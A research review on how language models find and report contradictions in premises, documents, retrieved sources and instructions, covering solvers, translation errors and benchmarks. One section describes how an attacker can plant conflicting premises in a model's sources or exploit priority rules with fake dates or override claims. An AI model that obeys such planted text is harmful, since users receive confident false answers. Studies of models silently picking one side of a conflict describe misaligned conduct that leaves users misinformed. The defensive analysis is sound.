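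Bao and colleagues also trained a Qwen2 model on varied data without the verification step, and it scored 0.972 on contradictions but only 0.525 on ordinary items. A model that almost always answered "False" could get similar scores if they count single questions, because "False" is the correct answer to 32 of 61 sampled questions from ordinary items (52%). Elsewhere, the paper reports what seems to be the same model, with the same scores on ordinary items (0.525) and items with a missing rule (0.405), but with 0.000 on contradictions. The verification step is essential for both contradictions and ordinary items if 0.000 is right, but if 0.972 is right, varied examples are enough for a high score on contradictions and the step mainly protects accuracy on ordinary items.

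Bao and colleagues use only one response to contradictions and leave others for future work. Their model should answer "False" to every question once it finds a conflict anywhere. So given P1 to P4 and the unrelated P5 ("Rex is a brown dog"), it should deny that Rex is a dog.

### Transfer and the Lean checks

To see whether the habit carries over to other material, the researchers gave an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the full training and tested it on two datasets it hadn't seen. LogicNLI contains logic problems in simple English, and MNLI contains pairs of ordinary sentences.

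| Training | LogicNLI | MNLI contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 58.5% | 34.1% |
| Varied examples without the verification step | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Worked examples that verify first | 92.4% | 78.3% |
| Full training | 98.2% | 89.4% |

All four versions were instructed to look for a contradiction before classifying an item, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the MNLI column covers only contradictory pairs, so a model that called every pair contradictory would score 100%, and the researchers give no false-alarm rate. MNLI also requires only comparing two sentences, whereas P1 to P4 require several inferences.

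Bao and colleagues want to replace their checker with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step and can handle statements about "all" and "some". They translated 187 questions into Lean automatically. Lean accepted a proof for 104 of the 105 questions with the answer "True" but for only 30 of the 82 with the answer "False". The benchmark counts a statement as false if it doesn't follow from the premises, but Lean requires a proof that it is false, and usually there isn't one. When the researchers removed an essential rule, Lean accepted none of the 20 "False" answers.

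Twelve of the conclusions sampled from the contradictory items follow from their premises, and Lean accepted all 12 proofs. This is correct, because in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, and so does its opposite. A proof checker therefore won't flag contradictory premises unless the task is to prove the contradiction.

A small pilot tested whether Lean could supply the reward for training a model on proofs. The task was to derive an absurdity from three premises: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and Socrates is not mortal. Lean's verdict matched the intended reward for all eight sample proofs, but the researchers wrote those proofs by hand and have not yet used Lean to train a model.

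### Asking a solver about P1 to P4

To check premises with an external solver, a language model first translates each premise into a formula. A solver such as Z3 then determines whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, it returns a set of conflicting premises. P1 to P3 become the three formulas used for version (b), P4 becomes $Wm$, which means that Moby is a whale, and P5 becomes a formula about Rex. The solver returns "unsat", short for "unsatisfiable".

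Along with this verdict, the solver returns an unsat core, a set of premises that may include some unrelated to the conflict. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes finding a core by deletion, and the same idea can shrink one. The program removes one premise at a time and reruns the solver. Removing any of P1 to P4 resolves the conflict, so the program puts each of those back. The premises are still inconsistent without P5, so P5 stays out. This leaves P1 to P4, which form a minimal unsatisfiable subset. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) defines this as an inconsistent set whose smaller subsets are all consistent.

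A minimal conflict may not be the shortest one in the text. Suppose the text also contains "Moby is not a whale". If the program tries leaving out that sentence first, it ends with P1 to P4 again, but if it starts with P1, it ends with only "Moby is a whale" and "Moby is not a whale". The text contains both conflicts, so the program has to run again after the user repairs one.

Solvers can also mislead when the user asks about Moby directly. To prove that he lives on land, a solver usually adds "Moby does not live on land" to the premises and shows that the result is inconsistent. Adding this to P1 to P4 does give an inconsistent set, so a tool that stops there will report that he lives on land. But adding "Moby lives on land" also gives an inconsistent set. If a statement and its denial are both incompatible with the premises, the premises themselves are inconsistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026)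 describes a model that learned to use this sign in training. When both additions gave inconsistent sets, it tested the premises alone and found the conflict.

### When the translation omits P4

Suppose the language model leaves out P4, perhaps because "Moby is a whale" looks like background. The solver correctly finds that the remaining premises can all be true, as they would be if there were no whales. The user reads that the premises are consistent, although the ones in the text contradict each other.

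A tool can catch this error by comparing the formulas with the text. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a "coverage check", which traces every formula back to a passage and flags anything missing or unsupported. Here, it would flag the sentence that has no formula. The solver can also check whether the other premises allow any whale to exist. They don't, which should make a user suspicious, since the text is about whales.

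The same situation occurs in real specifications. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Z3 to check 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. The set was consistent, but the check flagged two requirements as redundant. One covers what must happen if pressure in the vein line falls below its lower limit, while another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The two are compatible only because, under the formulas, the pressure never falls below the limit. Adding the fact that it has fallen, as P4 adds a whale, produces a contradiction.

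Hall and Eiers treat such a finding as a reason for an engineer to investigate, which seems right. A requirement may describe how the machine should normally operate, while the alarm is for when it fails. Whether the requirement and the alarm conflict depends on what "must stay above" means, which the solver can't determine.

### Other translation errors

Omission is only one way to lose a contradiction:

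| Error in translating P1 to P4 | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Inconsistent |
| P4 is missing | Consistent |
| P2 becomes "All mammals are whales" | Consistent |
| "Lives on land" has one symbol in P1 and an unrelated one in P3 | Consistent |
| P3 becomes "Some whale does not live on land" | Inconsistent |

Reversing P2 allows Moby to be a whale that isn't a mammal. Using two symbols for living on land removes the connection between P1 and P3. The last error is harmless because the weaker statement still contradicts P1 and P2.

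A model's own errors can also make consistent premises seem contradictory. In another example from *Sequent-Prover*, the model added assumptions that certain categories don't overlap, which made the problem inconsistent. The trained model traced the conflict to those assumptions and recovered the right answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this problem the "translation bottleneck". In the studies it covers, models usually write formulas that a program can read (more than 90% of the time for one common notation), but the formulas capture the text's meaning much less often. The program reports an error when a formula is ungrammatical, but it still returns a verdict when a well-formed formula misstates the text.

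*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured translation errors in three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. On three standard collections of simple English sentences, 66% to 74% of their translations matched the reference. If about 70% were right and errors were independent, a model would translate all four whale premises correctly only about 24% of the time. On a harder set of long sentences, only 692 of 3,000 translations were right. Another 1,288 were malformed, and the remaining 1,020, about a third of the total, could be read by a solver but had the wrong meaning.

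Asking a language model to check the translation didn't solve the problem. On the hard set, Clark and Katz gave the same three models 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 with one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. The best judge, Qwen, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of all three models rejected 26.8% of the wrong formulas.

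Clark and Katz instead derive the possible meanings of each sentence from a hand-built grammar of English and accept a translation only if it is equivalent to one of those meanings. When they required this for every premise and question in a problem, all the answers they obtained on the three standard collections were correct. But if even one sentence has no accepted translation, the whole problem goes unanswered, so they obtained answers to only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions. They also adapted the system to the vocabulary and conventions of each collection, so it would probably cover less of an ordinary document.

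Even an approved translation can hide a contradiction. The grammar also allowed sentences like "Some whale does not live on land" to be read as "No whale lives on land", which few English speakers would intend. If the text doesn't mention Moby, only the "some whale" reading contradicts P1 and P2.

Newer models probably translate better. Hall and Eiers had Claude turn its 64 formulas back into English and then into logic again, and all 64 came back equivalent to the originals. This is a fairly weak test because, as Clark and Katz point out, a mistake made in one direction can go undetected when the result is translated back.

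When the researchers had Claude translate each of the 64 requirements five times, however, the formulas for 12 of them weren't all equivalent. In their example, a permitted temperature range of 33 to 40°C included both endpoints in one translation, neither in another, and only 40°C in a third. If another requirement set the temperature to exactly 40°C, the specification would be consistent or contradictory depending on which translation the solver received. After Claude rewrote the 12 requirements more precisely, all the translations of each one were equivalent. The new wording may not match what the requirement's original author meant, so Hall and Eiers show it to the user for review.

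### Checking the reasoning instead of the premises

A tool can also check the steps of a model's reasoning. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic and uses Z3 to test it against what the argument has already established. If the step contradicts what came before, the tool reports a contradiction. If it neither contradicts nor follows from what came before, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the text or in common sense. The step fails as "ungrounded" if the language model finds no suitable premise, or as "untranslatable" if it can't express the step in the logic.

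Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers ran the tool on logic puzzles, questions about biomedical articles and questions about tax law:

| Task | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when it passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

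When the reasoning passes, the answer is much more likely to be correct in the puzzles, but only slightly more likely in the biomedical questions. Most failed reasoning had an ungrounded step. When the researchers had Claude revise its reasoning using the errors found, about 60% of the puzzle reasoning passed, but the share of correct answers fell slightly, to about 74%. Revision evidently made the reasoning easier to verify without improving the answers.

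With contradictory premises, the method has a more basic gap, because it can miss a premise that the argument doesn't use. Suppose a model reasons that Moby is a whale, whales are mammals and mammals live on land, so Moby lives on land. The text supports every step, and P1, P2 and P4 are consistent, so the argument would pass. P3 affects the check only if the tool translates it, and no step of the argument requires that. If the tool leaves P3 out, it repeats the error of a model that follows the chain from KRV to MIB and never compares it with "WEX is false". To avoid this, a tool has to translate all the premises and test them together before it checks any argument.

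Feng and colleagues acknowledge that translations can be wrong, and their main example contains a subtle error of this kind. Charlie was born in 2005, and the tool adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. From this it proves that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The paper claims that the tool would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction, but Z3 would find the two statements compatible, because a 14-year-old satisfies both limits. Readers know that someone born in 2005 was at least 17 in 2023, but the formula given to the solver sets only a maximum age.

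### Deciding whether to trust "unsat"

When a solver returns "unsat", either the text is contradictory or the translation is wrong. Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens (2025), in *VERUS-LM*, assume the translation is wrong, so their system gives the language model the conflicting formulas and tells it to try again. This is sensible for their purpose, since a description of an insurance policy or a logic puzzle should be consistent. Applied to P1 to P4, it would push the model to change a correct translation. If the model changed "all mammals" to "most mammals", the conflict would disappear and the user would never learn of it.

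*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) avoids this by letting the model either correct a formula that misrepresents the text or leave the formulas alone if the problem really has no solution. The prompt lists the conflicting formulas so the model can compare them with the original wording. The method allows at most three rounds of repair.

A tool can also show the same list to a person. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) uses the conflicting set to show which claims in a contract have to change. For the whale premises, a user would see four short sentences and could quickly check whether the tool had read them correctly, which makes a false alarm easy to catch. A verdict of "consistent" is much harder to check because it comes with no such list, and the translation may have left out the sentence that matters.

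## Whether short tests predict behaviour with documents and instructions

Users rarely give a chatbot four short premises. They are more likely to give it a contract, some search results or a page of instructions, where two conflicting sentences may be far apart. The surrounding text may also show how to resolve the conflict.

### Two policy documents

Suppose a whale-watching company has two documents on its website. Its terms of sale offer a full refund to anyone who cancels at least 48 hours ahead. One page of its booking guide says each trip costs £200, including a £50 deposit, and another page says customers who cancel get back everything except the deposit. Ana cancels three days ahead and asks the company's chatbot how much she will get back.

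The terms imply £200 and the guide implies £150. As with Moby, the contradiction takes a few steps to find and depends on a particular case. If nobody ever cancelled in time, every sentence in both documents could be true.

Nothing in P1 to P4 shows which premise to give up, but real documents often do:

| What the chatbot also knows | Right answer for Ana |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | At least £150; the other £50 depends on which document applies |
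| The guide is newer and replaces the terms | £150 |
| The terms prevail if the two documents conflict | £200 |
| The rule about deposits comes from a stranger's forum post, not the guide | £200 |

A newer date alone wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the guide might be a careless summary of terms that still bind the company. But a model that refused to answer whenever two statements conflicted would be needlessly unhelpful in the last three cases.

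### Rules with a stated priority

*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can follow rules about which statement prevails. In its simplest illustration, Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. The last rule has priority over the rule that birds fly, so Tweety does not fly. Similarly, giving P3 ("No whale lives on land") priority over P1 would settle where Moby lives.

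The test items describe an imaginary board game. In one, a frog has $81, a lion $48 and a dog $3. Under the first rule, the frog builds a power plant if it has more money than the lion and dog combined, which it does. Under the second rule, which has priority, anything that attacks a certain field does not build a power plant. Nothing shows that the frog attacks the field, so the first rule applies and the frog builds the plant.

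A model must therefore check whether the higher rule applies before using it. If Ana had cancelled only a day ahead, the terms would not entitle her to anything, so she would get £150 under the guide even if the terms prevailed over it.

Kazemi and colleagues found that 2023 models did poorly on BoardgameQA, even after training on it. There seem to be no published scores for current models. The possible answers are "proved", "disproved" and "unknown", and priorities among the rules resolve every conflict, so a model that only reported a conflict would get no credit. BoardgameQA therefore measures a different skill from the tests that reward abstention, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

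### Contradictions within one document

In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) collected 449 documents that contradict themselves and 442 consistent ones, averaging about 38 sentences each. GPT-4 was the best of the four models they tested, but they still considered it unreliable.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same documents in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*. Using a method that combines several of the model's answers, they detected 78.7% of the inconsistent documents but also flagged 29.7% of the consistent ones. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is 0.49, even though the prompt asked the model to look for inconsistencies.

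Tan and colleagues also checked whether the model named the right sentence. ContraDoc marks one sentence in each document as inconsistent, but a contradiction usually involves at least two, so a model that found the conflict but named only the other sentence would get no credit. Because a model could guarantee a hit by naming every sentence, they also measured how many of the named sentences were correct.

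Newer models still miss many errors in long texts. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a test with errors planted in 24 scientific papers. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors on its own and 71.6% as part of a reviewing system. The same model recognised 95% of the impossible puzzles in the easier MathConstraint set, so a high score on short problems doesn't guarantee a similar score on documents. The comparison is loose because the planted errors include miscalculations and other mistakes as well as contradictions.

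Distance can't explain all the missed errors either. GPT-5.5 on its own found 67.0% of the errors in the papers' claims but only 45.8% of the small mathematical errors, such as a reversed sign, which a reader can catch by checking a single equation.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones that people make. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests reviewing systems on contradictions written by GPT-4.1. In a check of 50 of these, only 8% sounded obviously machine-made, but the paper warns that the contradictions may still not resemble genuine mistakes.

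### Contradictions between sources

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and answer from the passages they retrieve, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) tested models on real conflicts in passages that Wikipedia's editors had tagged as contradictory. The researchers found that only 130 of the 261 tags they checked were valid, so people also report contradictions that aren't there.

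Hou and colleagues gave five models questions, each with two conflicting passages, and counted a reply as correct only if it gave both answers and made the conflict clear. They call a conflict implicit if the reader has to infer it. In one example, the first passage gives the number of survivors from the sinking of the Lusitania, and the second gives the death toll as 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard, which implies a different number of survivors, 764.

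On the 48 items that the researchers marked by hand, GPT-4 succeeded 6.3% of the time. In most of its other replies, it gave only one of the answers or favoured one over the other. A hint that the passages might conflict raised its score to 10.4%. The same hint raised Llama 3 70B from 10.4% to 43.8%, but almost all of that gain came from explicit conflicts. On implicit ones, Llama improved by two items. These models date from 2024, and there seem to be no newer scores on this test.

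Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, ran a similar test on newer models. They based its 309 cases on questions that people had asked working systems in fields such as law, medicine and finance. The share of conflicts that a model recognised in its reply ranged from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 26.9%.

All 13 models did better on cases with explicit instructions for handling conflicts. Miao and colleagues didn't assign those instructions at random, so the cases that had them may have been easier in other ways. Most of the conflicts were artificial, but the 27 natural ones were about as hard as the artificial ones.

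Models do much better when finding conflicts is their only task. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini checked whether sources disagreed about a claim. It detected 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 4% of the other cases. A company could run such a check on its policies before a chatbot uses them.

The right response to conflicting sources depends on why they disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted 458 questions by the cause of any disagreement in their search results. If some results are out of date, the model should prefer the recent ones. If experts disagree, it should summarise both sides. If a result is misinformation, the model should ignore it.

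When models weren't told the cause of the disagreement, they responded in the expected way 59% to 68% of the time. Telling them raised this rate by 24 percentage points on average. For conflicting opinions, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 36.2% to 87.9%. The model could evidently present a debate, but often failed to recognise that the question called for one. A short test with no dates or named sources can't reveal this weakness.

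### Contradictory instructions

Instructions can't be true or false, but they conflict when no reply can satisfy all of them. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 detailed requests and added conflicting requirements. One request requires an email to have exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten.

When He and colleagues asked models whether a request contained a conflict, the best ones did well. The published F1 scores, which combine missed conflicts and false alarms in one number, make it possible to work out the two rates separately:

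| Model | Conflicts detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 26% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 13% | 0.72 |

When the models were asked only to carry out a request containing one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported them to the user 45% of the time. GPT-4o did so at most 2.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 usually did not report them either. PCBench found the same gap between detecting a conflict and reporting it in its tests on mathematics problems.

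He and colleagues then told four models to check for conflicts and ask the user about any they found:

| Model | Conflicts mentioned, no instruction | Conflicts mentioned, with instruction | False alarms, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% |

The instruction made the models report most conflicts, but it also made them question many requests that contained no conflict. GPT-4o had a much lower false-alarm rate when its only task was to say whether a conflict existed. A separate check before the main task might therefore work better than one long instruction, though He and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

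When a model carried out a contradictory request without comment, it was more likely to follow a later requirement than an earlier one. The position of the contradiction also affected some models' scores on chains of rules.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with less precise instructions. They told five small and medium-sized models to adopt two opposing roles, such as a buyer's and a seller's, with neither taking priority. When asked directly, the models said in 72% of replies that the roles were incompatible. While doing a task, they said so in only 22% of replies and mentioned some tension in another 36%. In the buyer and seller case, the models took the buyer's side in 48% of replies and the seller's in 14%.

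These roles don't contradict each other as strictly as P1 to P4 do, since an adviser can sometimes serve both a buyer and a seller. Lee and colleagues also used no compatible pairs as controls, so the 72% may partly reflect a general tendency to call roles incompatible.

### What flagging does for Ana

A good reply to Ana would be: "You will get at least £150. The terms of sale promise the full £200, but the booking guide excludes the £50 deposit. Please ask the company which document applies." She would then know what is certain and what to ask, and if she forwarded the reply, the company would learn that its documents conflict.

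There is some evidence that flagging possible conflicts helps people find inconsistencies. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a trial of a browser extension that highlights claims that may conflict with other Wikipedia articles. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the extension than without it. The trial was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies.

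Even with the flag, someone with authority over the documents has to decide who keeps the £50. Until then, every customer in Ana's position will get the same warning, and a program that issues refunds automatically will need a rule for what to pay.

### Premises that an attacker adds

A conflict may also be deliberate. Someone who can add text to a model's sources, for example by editing a public web page, can add a premise that conflicts with the true ones. If the model picks one premise without mentioning the conflict, it may pick the attacker's, and the user will see an ordinary, confident answer.

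Conflicting evidence can mislead a model. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when researchers introduced conflicting evidence, Qwen3-8B's score for correct answers fell from 86.0 to 21.9 in one setting but only to 76.2 in another. The study did not test real attacks. Cattan and colleagues' collection includes real cases of misinformation, but only five.

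Flagging would make such an attack visible, because the user would see two conflicting claims and could check where each came from. But an attacker who only wanted to prevent the model from answering could still contradict enough true statements to make a cautious model abstain from most questions. Flagging also would not expose a false premise that no other source contradicts.

Priority rules can help the attacker too. If the model gives priority to recent pages, the attacker can put a recent date on the false page. If it follows any document containing a claim that it overrides the others, the attacker can include that claim. A safer rule would rank sources by who can edit them, which the attacker can't change just by writing more text.

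### Evidence on transfer

No published study seems to have measured how well models' scores on short contradictory arguments correlate with the same models' scores on tests with documents or instructions.

The closest evidence compares artificial and real versions of one task. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models can find discrepancies between scientific papers and their code. Models' scores on planted and real discrepancies had a correlation of 0.94. This supports using planted errors to rank models, but the task was the same in both cases. The paper also notes that general ability might explain part of the correlation.

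*SynthDocBench* (2026), which tests document reading but not contradictions, compares models' results on its artificial documents with their results on an established test. The rank correlation was 0.657 across only six models. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six.

Published scores allow a rough comparison for contradictions. Seven models, or close versions of them, appear in both PCBench, which uses short mathematics problems, and EnterpriseRAG:

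| Model | Flaws reported unprompted in PCBench | Conflicts recognised in EnterpriseRAG |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (V3.1 in EnterpriseRAG) | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 35.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 26.8% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.7% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 44.3% |

The rank correlation between the models' PCBench and EnterpriseRAG scores is −0.32, mostly because DeepSeek-R1 came last on PCBench and first on EnterpriseRAG. Without it, the correlation is about 0.09. Seven models are far too few to show that the two skills are unrelated. Several of the models also changed between the tests, PCBench includes flaws other than contradictions, and about a third of the EnterpriseRAG cases included instructions about conflicts. Still, anyone who used PCBench scores to choose a model for company documents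 would have ranked DeepSeek-R1 last.

A proper study would give several dozen models the whale items, pairs of policy documents and conflicting instructions, with consistent versions of each as controls. It would score separately whether a model finds a conflict and whether it reports it. Because stronger models tend to do better on most tests, the study would also have to check whether the whale items predict anything about how models handle Ana's refund that an ordinary reasoning score doesn't.
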